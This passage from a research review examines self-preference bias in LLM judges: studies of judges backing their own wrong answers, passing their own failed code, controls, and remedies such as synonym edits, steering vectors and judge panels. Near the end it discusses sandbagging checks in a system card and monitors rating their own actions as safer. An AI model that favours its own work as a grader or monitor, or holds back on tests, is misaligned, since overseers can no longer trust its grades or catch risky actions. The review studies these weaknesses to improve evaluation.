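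The 89.6% also makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is for many judges. It averages the percentage reductions across judges and tasks, and some of those reductions exceed 100%. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, was less willing to back its own wrong answers on MMLU than other models' wrong answers, which counts as a reduction of 167%. Results like that offset the ones in which a real bias remained. Of the 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 still show an excess that is statistically significant at the 5% level. In those 28, the control accounts for about 75% of the self-preference on average, so about a quarter is left. (Selecting the significant results exaggerates the remainder somewhat.)

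### Which judges kept a bias?

The remaining bias was concentrated in certain models and tasks. This table shows some of the largest excesses and some cases in which the bias disappeared:

| Judge | Task | Backed its own worse answer | Excess over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
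| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Maths | 48.1% | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | News highlights | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4 | One-sentence news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

On MMLU, the excess grew steadily with the size of the Qwen model, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. That agrees with the earlier finding that larger models have more harmful self-preference, although the effect is much smaller than it first seemed. On maths, seven of the eleven judges had no excess. The maths results are the least certain, because strong models made so few mistakes. The 20.0 points for Qwen2.5 72B come from only 20 wrong answers.

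GPT-4's preference for its own news summaries, which Panickssery and colleagues had reported in 2024, disappeared. When its own summary was the worse of the two, GPT-4 was less likely to choose it than to choose another model's losing summary. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against its own work, because the other models' losing summaries could still have been better than GPT-4's. They came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and another model with 405 billion parameters, all newer than GPT-4, and GPT-5 had judged them worse only than the summaries they were compared with. GPT-4's choices may reflect this difference in quality, which could also hide a small preference for its own work.

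This weakness affects the control in general, because two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues checked whether the judges and the models that replaced them were similarly capable overall, and found that their success rates were closely correlated (0.85).

A judge may also repeat its own mistake when grading. Suppose a model wrongly answers B to a multiple-choice question and, as the judge, still rates B as correct. It will tend to prefer its own B to another model's C, which is also wrong. This looks like favouritism, but the judge would have rated B just as highly if another model had given that answer.

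To test for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. Three large judges still preferred their own version. Averaged across maths, MMLU and code, the excess was about 8 points for Qwen2.5 72B, 12 for Qwen2.5 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. But these estimates depend on which models are used for comparison. When they instead used the two models closest to the judge in overall ability, the excess was still about 8 points for Qwen2.5 72B but only about 4 for Qwen2.5 32B and 2 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the two smaller figures could be due to chance. Qwen2.5 72B is therefore the most convincing example of a judge with a real bias toward its own wrong answers.

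The control also complicates a proposed remedy, having judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges backed fewer of their own wrong answers when they did this. For Qwen2.5 32B on maths, harmful self-preference fell from 71.0% to 56.2%, and it was 34.6% for a version of the model trained for long reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with the control and found no consistent benefit. With reasoning, the excess was lower on MMLU for all five judges they tested, but higher on maths for three of the five. These comparisons are only rough, because the runs with reasoning included many more wrong answers than the runs without it.

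### Grading against a checklist

In the experiments described so far, a judge chose between two answers. Developers increasingly have judges grade one answer at a time against a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. This might leave less room for bias, especially if the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by having twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade their own answers and each other's.

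On a set of 177 programming problems, the judges had to decide whether each program satisfied each of 5,685 tests, and running the programs gave the true answers. Pombal and colleagues looked at the tests that a program had failed and counted how often a judge marked them as passed. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own programs by its average error rate on programs from unrelated models:

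| Judge | Own failures marked as passed | Unrelated models' failures marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it missed more than a third of the failures in its own programs. Self-preference was much weaker on simple instructions such as avoiding commas. GPT-5 wrongly passed 7 of its 32 failures on these (22%), compared with an average of 15% for unrelated models, and the difference could be due to chance. On the same instructions, judges showed less self-preference when they graded answers against a rubric than when they chose between two answers.

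The difficulty of the questions could still explain the ratios for programming. GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its mistakes may be subtle, while weaker models make obvious ones. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. If subtle mistakes were the whole explanation, each judge's ratio should fall to about 1 within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and zero in the group that was easiest to grade. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, though it was higher in the others.

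They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. This comparison is their closest to the control used by Roytburg and colleagues. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failed program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as likely as GPT-oss-120B's, and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen 3 235B's. Test difficulty can't explain these gaps, because both programs failed the same tests.

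Pombal and colleagues probably understate their margins of error, because they calculated them as if every verdict were independent. Each comparison covers between 209 and 247 failed tests, but the problems have about 32 tests each, and one faulty program can fail many of them at once. A judge that misunderstands the program may get all of those verdicts wrong.

The other reason is that two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote its program, it may misread the problem again when it grades the program and conclude that the code is correct. It would then pass anyone's program that contained the same mistake. GPT-5 could have this blind spot without recognizing its own code or favouring it. To check for this, researchers would have to show GPT-5 other models' programs with the same bug, much as Roytburg and colleagues did with matching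 wrong answers. Whatever the cause, the inflated score is a problem for a developer who relies on the grades.

The third benchmark consists of medical conversations, and many of its criteria are matters of opinion. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After adjusting for GPT-5's general generosity, they found that it scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference did, which could change the order of models with similar scores. A small Gemma model gave itself almost 11 extra points, while the two Llama judges overlooked fewer of their own failures than of other models'. When both GPT-5 and a comparable model had failed a criterion, GPT-5 was 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely to pass itself as to pass the other model. The bias is much smaller here than for programming, and these figures depend on the majority of the five judges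 being right.

### Measuring bias without an answer key

When a task has no answer key, researchers have to estimate quality in some other way. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human ratings and a linear regression. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ × own

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The leniency term allows some judges to be more generous than others, β is how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and γ is the bonus the judge gives its own answers. As an illustration, take a judge with no leniency term, a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. The full model also includes a bonus for answers by related models and adjustments for the six qualities that the raters scored,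 such as completeness and helpfulness.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this method to nine models' answers to 596 prompts and had three trained people rate every answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

This method accounts for differences in quality only as well as the human ratings measure them. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance was fairly low (0.28, where 1 is perfect). If a strong model's answers are better than the noisy ratings indicate, and the judge scores them accordingly, the regression will count some of that deserved credit as bias. The same problem could make a weak model appear to underrate its own answers. This might explain some of the contrast between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B.

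Another approach is to compare only answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They then measured how often a judge picked its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that didn't include the judge's answers. They first required each judge to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality, because a judge that chooses at random would look fair.

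Yang and colleagues found that among 20 models, the more capable ones often weren't less biased, and were sometimes more biased. But their definition of equal quality is stricter than their measurements can support. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Human experts who sorted answers into groups of similar quality agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had chosen difficult pairs. So in some "equal" pairs, one answer was probably better, and strong models may have been right to choose their own.

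### The same answer, a different judge

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues avoids comparing different answers. It takes one answer and asks whether the model that wrote it ranks it higher than the other judges do:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own model

A positive result means that the model placed its answer closer to first place than the others did. The average was 1.22 places out of a possible seven, and all eight models had a positive result. The ranks in this table follow from the study's win rates and overall averages:

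| Model | Own-answer win rate | Average rank from other judges | Average rank from itself | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Opus had the highest win rate, but its rank bias was a third of Sol's. Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges ranked them slightly below the middle.

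Ranks are important here because raw scores can be misleading. A strict judge can score its own answers low and everyone else's even lower. Terra, for example, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

The result held up when Ansari and colleagues changed the procedure. On a sample of 100 questions without grading criteria, the average rank bias was 1.26. In simulated consultations with patients, it was between 0.53 and 0.62, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Revealing each answer's author to the judges slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. The order of the answers made no difference to the average.

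This design handles the problem with raw win rates well, because an answer's quality doesn't depend on who ranks it. But it doesn't measure harmful self-preference, because nobody has established which answers were medically worse. The doctors' review that could establish this is not yet complete, and Sol may sometimes be right when it disagrees with the other judges.

It also has no equivalent of the control that Roytburg and colleagues used. Suppose Sol favors short, cautious medical answers. It will write answers in that style and rank them highly, but it would also rank another model's short, cautious answers highly. If every model writes in the style it rates highly, every model will have a positive rank bias, even if none responds to authorship itself. A fairer test would have Sol rank another model's answers that gave the same advice as its own in a similar style.

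Whether a judge's bias comes from taste or favouritism matters less when choosing between models. According to Ansari and colleagues, OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks, and Sol and Terra had the two largest biases in the study. A benchmark that used either as its only judge would probably rank that model's answers higher than the consensus of other judges would, whatever the cause.

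## What causes self-preference, and what reduces it?

The way to reduce a judge's bias depends on what causes it. Suppose a model reads a long story, wrongly answers that the narrator is dead, and later, as a judge, prefers that answer to another model's correct one. It might have recognized its own writing and favoured it for that reason. The wording might have been easy for it to predict, and judges might favour predictable text whoever wrote it. It might have repeated its mistake about the narrator. Or the prompt might have labelled which answer was its own. Deleting the author's name would help only in the last case, and rewording the answer wouldn't correct the judge's mistake about the narrator.

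Some apparent self-preference comes from a judge's uncertainty rather than from any of these causes. Roytburg and colleagues used a control to show that unsure judges often choose other models' wrong answers too. Most of the experiments below lack that control, so they are better evidence of what changes a judge's preference than of how large the bias is.

### Training models to recognize themselves

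If recognition causes self-preference, a model that gets better at recognizing its own outputs should also favour them more. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means giving the finished models a little extra training. They trained each model to pick its own summary from the same kind of pairs as in their self-recognition test. They then showed each model pairs of summaries of new articles and asked, in separate conversations, which summary it had written and which it preferred.

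This table gives the average probability that GPT-3.5 put on its own one-sentence summary. A score of 0.5 means no tendency either way.

| Extra training | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Self-recognition, 2 examples | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Self-recognition, 10 examples | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Self-recognition, 500 examples | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Picking the longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 |
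| Picking the summary with more vowels | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Picking the more readable summary | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The two scores rose together, and the effect carried over to another kind of summary. After 500 examples with one-sentence summaries, the scores on news highlights rose from 0.48 to 0.74 and from 0.43 to 0.75.

The last three rows are control tasks unrelated to authorship. Panickssery and colleagues included them to check whether fine-tuning in general disturbs the relationship between the scores. It didn't, and the control models fell on the same straight line as the others. The researchers take these results as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognize it.

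But the control tasks also suggest that a model may keep making the choice it was trained to make even when the question changes. A model trained to pick the longer summary learns nothing about who wrote it, yet its self-recognition and self-preference scores still match. When GPT-3.5 was trained to compare lengths on news highlights, its scores there fell to 0.17 and 0.19, presumably because its own highlights were usually shorter. It seems to have kept picking the longer text for every question. This habit would be easy to learn because all the prompts were similar and asked for a reply of "1" or "2". A model trained to pick its own summary could likewise have kept picking it when asked for the better one, which would raise both scores without recognition causing the preference.

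Even before the extra training, the more confident GPT-3.5 was that it had written a summary, the more it tended to prefer that summary (Kendall's τ = 0.41). If you pick two articles at random, the one with the more confident claim of authorship also has the stronger preference about 70% of the time. But the cause could run in either direction, as Davidson and colleagues found that many models claim to have written whichever answer they think is best.

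The Llama 2 results add little evidence. Panickssery and colleagues report that training raised the model's recognition accuracy above 90%, but their detailed scores range from 0.45 to 0.79 after training on 500 examples. Its recognition score on one-sentence summaries was slightly lower after training on summaries of that kind.

Pombal and colleagues looked for the link without extra training. They asked nine open models whether they had written various outputs, then compared how the models graded the outputs they claimed and those they didn't. They used the same ratio as the one given earlier for GPT-5's programs, where 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.88 for programs the judges recognized as their own. It was 0.72 for the judges' own programs that they didn't recognize, so they graded those more strictly than other models' code. On medical conversations the ratios were 1.01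 and 0.78, and on simple instructions the difference was too small to be clear. These results fit the recognition explanation, but a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a good one may be more likely both to pass it and to claim it.

### Do judges just like predictable text?

A model's own text is usually more predictable to it than other text. If judges favour predictable text, they will favour their own even without recognising it. Suppose a judge picks the more predictable of two answers 70% of the time, and its own answer is the more predictable one in 90% of pairs. It will then pick its own answer 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), even if authorship itself has no effect on its choice.

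Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on conversations and human votes from Chatbot Arena. They first measured each judge's bias by comparing how often it agreed with the voters when they liked its answer and when they liked the other one. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, a gap of 52 points and the largest among eight models. (Voters had preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so some of the votes against it may have been careless or a matter of taste.)

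Wataoka and colleagues then computed the perplexity of both answers under the judge's own probabilities and grouped the pairs by the difference. They could do this for six open models, four of which favored the more predictable answer more strongly than the human voters did. For those four, authorship seemed to add nothing. At a given difference in perplexity, the judge chose an answer about as often whether or not it was the author. The researchers conclude that perplexity is the essence of the bias.

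That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. GPT-4 had the largest bias, but OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to include it in the perplexity test. Newer Llama models also favoured predictable text more than people did, but the data had no human votes on those models' answers, so that result doesn't measure self-preference. Nobody changed an answer's perplexity while keeping everything else the same. A predictable answer may also be clearer, more conventional or closer to the judge's beliefs, and any of these could explain the judge's preference.

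Other measurements suggest a smaller role for perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had the judge model M-Prometheus-14B compare answers in different languages, and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which account for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when differences in perplexity were equal, the judge tended to prefer English answers over Chinese ones.

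Pombal and colleagues compared judges' own outputs with other outputs that were about equally predictable. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio was 0.94 for simple instructions and 1.03 for medical conversations, so hardly any bias remained. For programs it was still 1.48. Few of the judges' own outputs had high perplexity, and the estimates for those are too uncertain to use.

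### Replacing two words with synonyms

Experimenters can also change the text and see whether the judge changes its verdict. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of around 4,200 words and give a short reason for each choice. The models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. Before some comparisons, a separate Llama model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms.

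The edit made judges less likely to back their own wrong answers. The exact figures are available for four judges:

| Judge | Backed its own wrong answer | After the edit | Identified its own answer | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

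Surprisingly, changing just two words affects the judges' preferences. To check whether the synonyms made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng had 30 people compare 500 answers with their edited versions, and the people saw no difference in quality. The same edits also affected the judges much less when the answer was another model's, so the effect depends largely on the judge having written the answer itself.

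Mahbub and Feng attribute the change to reduced self-recognition. In their five main judges, identifying an answer as one's own correlated at 0.63 with favouring it when it was wrong. The table doesn't fit this explanation as well, because Mistral rarely identified its own answer but favoured its wrong answers about as often as GPT-oss, which identified most of its own. If recognition explains Mistral's behaviour, it must be a kind that Mistral can't report.

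Familiarity could explain Mahbub and Feng's result just as well. The principle behind DetectGPT implies that replacing two words of an answer with synonyms makes it less familiar, particularly to the model that wrote it, which is the pattern they found.

They also tried the approach on code. Another model rewrote a judge's faulty programs in a different style, and the researchers kept only rewrites that produced the same outputs as the originals. Llama 3.3 70B then correctly preferred GPT-3.5's working program 54.5% of the time, up from 22.7%. Those percentages are rough, since they probably represent 12 and 5 cases out of 22. The judge identified its own code about as often as before (14.3%, compared with 13.6%), which again suggests the verdict doesn't depend on explicit recognition. Llama 3.1 70B didn't improve when it judged its own programs against GPT-4o's.

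As a remedy, word replacement is cheap and needs no access to the judge's internals. Its weakness is that it also discourages the judge from backing its own right answers. Let p be the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is the right one. If the edit reduces votes for its wrong answers by a and votes for its right answers by b, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × a − p × b

DeepSeek-V3's answer was correct in 66% of pairs, so *a* has to be almost twice *b* before the edit improves its overall accuracy. That accuracy fell by 2.8 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 5.4 points. Six of the nine judges improved at least slightly. This is a problem because the most capable of the five main judges, which had the most correct answers to lose, also had the most pronounced harmful self-preference.

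### When the judge agrees with the answer

Small changes of style help a little, but harmful self-preference went up when Mahbub and Feng tried to remove the difference in style altogether. They had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. The judges also became better at identifying their own answers.

The paper attributes this to shared belief. With the style equalized, the answers differed mainly in what they claimed. The judge picked the claim it agreed with, both when asked which answer was right and when asked which was its own. Its own answer was wrong in these cases, so the judge repeated its mistake by agreeing with it.

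Another possibility is that a judge produces a weaker argument when asked to rewrite one whose conclusion it rejects. Verdicts from a third model on the original and paraphrased versions would help show whether this happened. Either way, it would be a mistake to use paraphrasing by the judge as a remedy. Paraphrasing both answers with an unrelated model might work better, but the disagreement about the facts would remain.

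To compare the effects of style and belief, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations, so that the judge's wrong choice came with the rival's explanation and the rival's right choice came with the judge's. The three stronger judges picked the right choice more often than before, so an explanation in their own words sometimes outweighed their earlier opinion. The two weaker judges stuck to their wrong choice more often. Quality may explain part of this, because strong models probably write more convincing explanations than weak ones, and a judge that follows the better explanation would behave the same way.

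Shared belief doesn't fully explain self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues compared a judge's wrong answer with another model's answer that made the same mistake, Qwen2.5 72B still preferred its own. But developers can't completely remove the influence of a judge's beliefs, because it needs them to judge. Mahbub and Feng suggest aiming for a judge that doesn't rely too heavily on its initial opinion.

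*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also identifies response style and the judge's post-training data as influences on self-preference, and both fit this mixed picture. The post-training data could shape both the judge's opinions and its taste.

### What if the prompt says who wrote it?

Text written by a model always carries some trace of its style, so Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models choose from a fixed list instead. They gave ten current models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 200 one-sentence ingredients for a story, such as events and characters. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful and repeated this 30 times, without writing any stories. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

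The models couldn't be identified by their phrasing, but they had different preferences. Given a selection, a simple classifier correctly identified which of the ten models had made it 50.7% of the time, about five times the rate for guessing.

Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 gave its own an extra 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best, so its high opinion of them was mostly shared. To separate bias from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression:

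score = baseline + β × own + judge + selector + selection

Here "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The judge term accounts for how strict each judge is, the selector term for how well each model chooses, and the selection term for the quality of each particular set. β is the remaining bonus a judge gives its own selections.

With all ten judges, the self-preference bonus, β, was 0.18. Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores. A judge like that can appear to favour itself if its selections are poor, because it scores them as high as everything else. Without those two judges, β was 0.003. β was also not clearly different from zero when the researchers kept all ten judges and let the bonus vary by judge.

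So on average there was no blind self-preference, but judges differed considerably. In the version that let the bonus vary, its standard deviation across judges was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the quality rated. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections and others undervalue them by a similar amount. This variation matters because a developer uses a particular judge rather than the average of ten.

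In the second experiment, the researchers added a label saying who had made each selection. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally in the blind test, one its own and one by another model. The judge then rated each selection twice, once labeled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so each label was true half the time.

| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
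|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, while the real author made no measurable difference. The label's effect was largest for dimensionality (0.57), meaning how much the ingredients depend on each other, and originality (0.53).

All ten judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own than to work labeled as another model's, but the gap arose in different ways. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 under the "own" label and barely changed them under the "other" label. GPT-5.5 left its scores unchanged under the "own" label and lowered them by 0.34 under the "other" label, so "self-preference" is a slightly misleading name for what looks more like a bias against other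 models.

Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a 10-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. If the model simply favored its own work, the label wouldn't lower feasibility scores. Perhaps the label makes the model score a proposal as it would a typical model-written one, which would include rating it as hard to carry out.

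Panickssery and colleagues had run a similar test in 2024 using real names as labels. With correct labels, GPT-4 gave its own one-sentence summaries a preference score of 0.73. When the researchers swapped the labels, the score fell to 0.32, so GPT-4 now preferred the other summary, which was labeled with its name. The swap hardly changed GPT-4's score on news highlights (0.94 and 0.89) and made no real difference to Llama 2. GPT-4 was also the strongest model in the test, so its name carried a reputation as well as indicating authorship. The anonymous labels that Chae and colleagues used avoid this problem.

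Hiding authorship from the judge is the obvious remedy, but it won't always help, though it doesn't make judgments less accurate when authorship is irrelevant to the task. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges were slightly more biased when authorship was hidden than when it was shown. A prompt can also imply authorship without a label, for example by placing an answer in the judge's own earlier turn.

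### Does Claude grade Claude more kindly?

Labels matter in practice because developers use their own models to grade their own models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 of the new model's transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and score each from 0 to 10 for signs that the model was holding back, or sandbagging. A researcher then read the twenty transcripts that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for being concerning in general, and one showed what Anthropic considered real sandbagging-related behaviour. With a cut-off that low, scoring a transcript one point too leniently could keep a person from seeing it.

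For the same card, Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, puts this bias at under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller and older Haiku 4.5 had a measurable bias, and Sonnet 4.6, the grader in the example above, was in between.

These results are more reassuring than those of Chae and colleagues, who found a gap of about 0.30 points on a 7-point scale between the two labels for Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks may account for the difference, because there are few firm standards for judging story ingredients, so a label has more room to affect the score, while a transcript contains specific behaviour that a grader can point to. However, a small average effect could hide larger effects on borderline transcripts, which are the ones that matter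 for a cut-off.

### Which explanations can be true together?

The recognition explanation has two steps. The judge has to detect that a text is its own, and that has to change its verdict. Label experiments replace the first step with a label, so they test only the second. A judge that responds to labels but can't detect its own work would show no bias in a blind test and a clear bias in a labelled one, which is what Chae and colleagues found on average. Their results therefore support the second step but don't show that judges carry out the first when they read unlabelled text.

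Familiarity and recognition partly overlap. If implicit recognition means the extra certainty that G. and Lindsey measured after unsurprising words, then it could affect a judge through a preference for familiar text. Explicit recognition seems to rely on something other than perplexity, which would explain how a judge like Mistral Small can favour its own answers without being able to identify them.

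A model's beliefs can also affect how predictable it finds a text. A model that interprets a story's narrator as dead will find the sentence "the narrator is dead" less surprising than a model that interprets the narrator as alive. Some of the effect that Wataoka and colleagues attribute to perplexity may therefore come from the model's agreement with what the text says.

Favouritism toward related models is easier to explain by familiarity or belief than by recognition of oneself. In the programming test by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 overlooked failures by its relative GPT-oss-120B about 12 times as often as failures by unrelated models. Models from one company often share training data, so they may write alike and make similar mistakes. (GPT-oss is also a fairly strong programmer, so its failures may have been harder to spot.)

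Perplexity can't explain the whole bias. In the label experiments, the judge rated the same selection in both conditions, and only the description of its author changed. Chae and colleagues also argue that familiarity should have produced a bias in their blind test, since each model has characteristic choices. That argument is weaker because the sentences came from a fixed list and appeared in random order, which removes most of what perplexity normally measures.

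To separate the remaining explanations, an experiment would need to have a judge compare a correct answer with two wrong ones, only one of which it wrote. The wrong answers would make the same mistake and be equally predictable to the judge. If it still chose its own wrong answer more often than the other, neither belief nor familiarity could explain the difference.

### Steering a judge away from itself

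With access to a model's activations, researchers can try to change the preference directly. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which judged its own one-sentence news summaries against GPT-3.5's. Three other models supplied reference verdicts by majority vote. That gave the researchers three groups of cases:

- **Biased votes:** Llama chose its own summary and the other judges preferred GPT-3.5's.
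- **Deserved votes for itself:** everyone preferred Llama's summary.
- **Deserved votes for the rival:** everyone preferred GPT-3.5's.

Researchers built one kind of steering vector by averaging the model's activations when it gave unbiased verdicts and subtracting the average for biased ones. They built a second kind by optimization, adjusting a vector step by step until adding it made the model switch from the biased choice to the other one. They also tried two simpler remedies. A prompt that warned the judge about self-preference corrected none of the biased votes. The other remedy was fine-tuning with DPO on examples from all three groups.

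The first three columns of this table show how many verdicts each method reversed when the judge's prompt hid the authors. A good method would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the next two. The last column applies those rates to an invented set of 100 verdicts, with 20 biased votes, 50 deserved votes for the judge's own output and 30 deserved votes for the rival's.

| Method | Biased votes reversed | Deserved votes for itself reversed | Deserved votes for the rival reversed | Correct out of 100 |
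|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% | 49 |
| Optimized vector | 97% | 47% | 50% | 61 |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% | 82 |

Both vectors reversed nearly all the biased votes, but both would make this judge much worse. The averaged vector mostly seems to push the judge toward the other summary, whether or not it is better. The optimized vector reversed about half of the correct verdicts, as coin flips would. DPO removed only half the bias, but it is the only method in the table that makes the judge slightly more accurate, though that gain depends on the invented mix of cases.

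Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that unjustified self-preference is at least partly a single direction in the model's activations, while justified self-preference may involve other directions. They may instead have found a direction for choosing between the two summaries, rather than one specific to bias. They tested mainly one small judge on one kind of text. The judge also tended to favour summaries by their position in the prompt, and they report that this interfered with the measurements even though they had discarded the inconsistent verdicts.

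### Panels and longer reasoning

A developer can also reduce the influence of any single judge by taking a majority vote of several models. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of a panel of five models from different families. On the programming tests, the self-preference ratio for GPT-5's programs was about 20 when GPT-5 judged alone and 4.2 when the panel judged. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On simple instructions, the panel was at least as accurate as its individual members, but the reductions in bias were small enough to be due to chance.

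Voting counteracts any cause of self-preference that affects only one judge, including a preference for its own style. It can't correct a mistake that most of the panel makes. Pombal and colleagues found such shared mistakes even on tests that every program had failed, where any agreement beyond chance had to be on a wrong verdict. A panel of five also requires running five models for every grade, which may be acceptable for a benchmark but too slow for checking an agent's every command.

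Researchers have found that disagreement among judges can identify the criteria most vulnerable to self-preference. Dropping those criteria reduces the bias, but developers who do this stop measuring some of the things that are hardest to judge.

There is no sign that longer reasoning makes a judge fairer to other models. On simple instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of verdicts right at its default setting, with a self-preference ratio of 0.98, which means no bias. At higher reasoning settings it got 92% right, but the ratio rose to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at every setting. These estimates are imprecise because both models made few mistakes on their own answers.

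## Does a monitor go easy on actions it took itself?

Suppose a coding agent finishes a patch, and the developer's software adds a message to the same conversation asking how risky the patch is. The message doesn't name an author, but the patch appears in the assistant's turn just above it, which implies that the assistant wrote it. Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appears in their own turn than when a user shows them the same action in a fresh conversation. This self-attribution bias was strongest when the model had in fact produced the action.

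### One action, three formats

Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed where the monitor saw it. In the baseline format, a user's message in a fresh conversation contains the action and asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in the same reply. In the previous-turn format, the action is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user's next message asks for the rating. Because the action doesn't change, its quality and style can't explain a difference in ratings between formats.

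They also varied who had produced the action. These were the four main tasks:

| Task | Source of the actions | What the monitor judges |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs | The monitor and other models | Whether the patch is correct |
| Fixing bugs in code with malicious comments | The monitor and other models | Security risk, and whether to approve the patch |
| 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them phishing or scams | Stored examples only | Risk |
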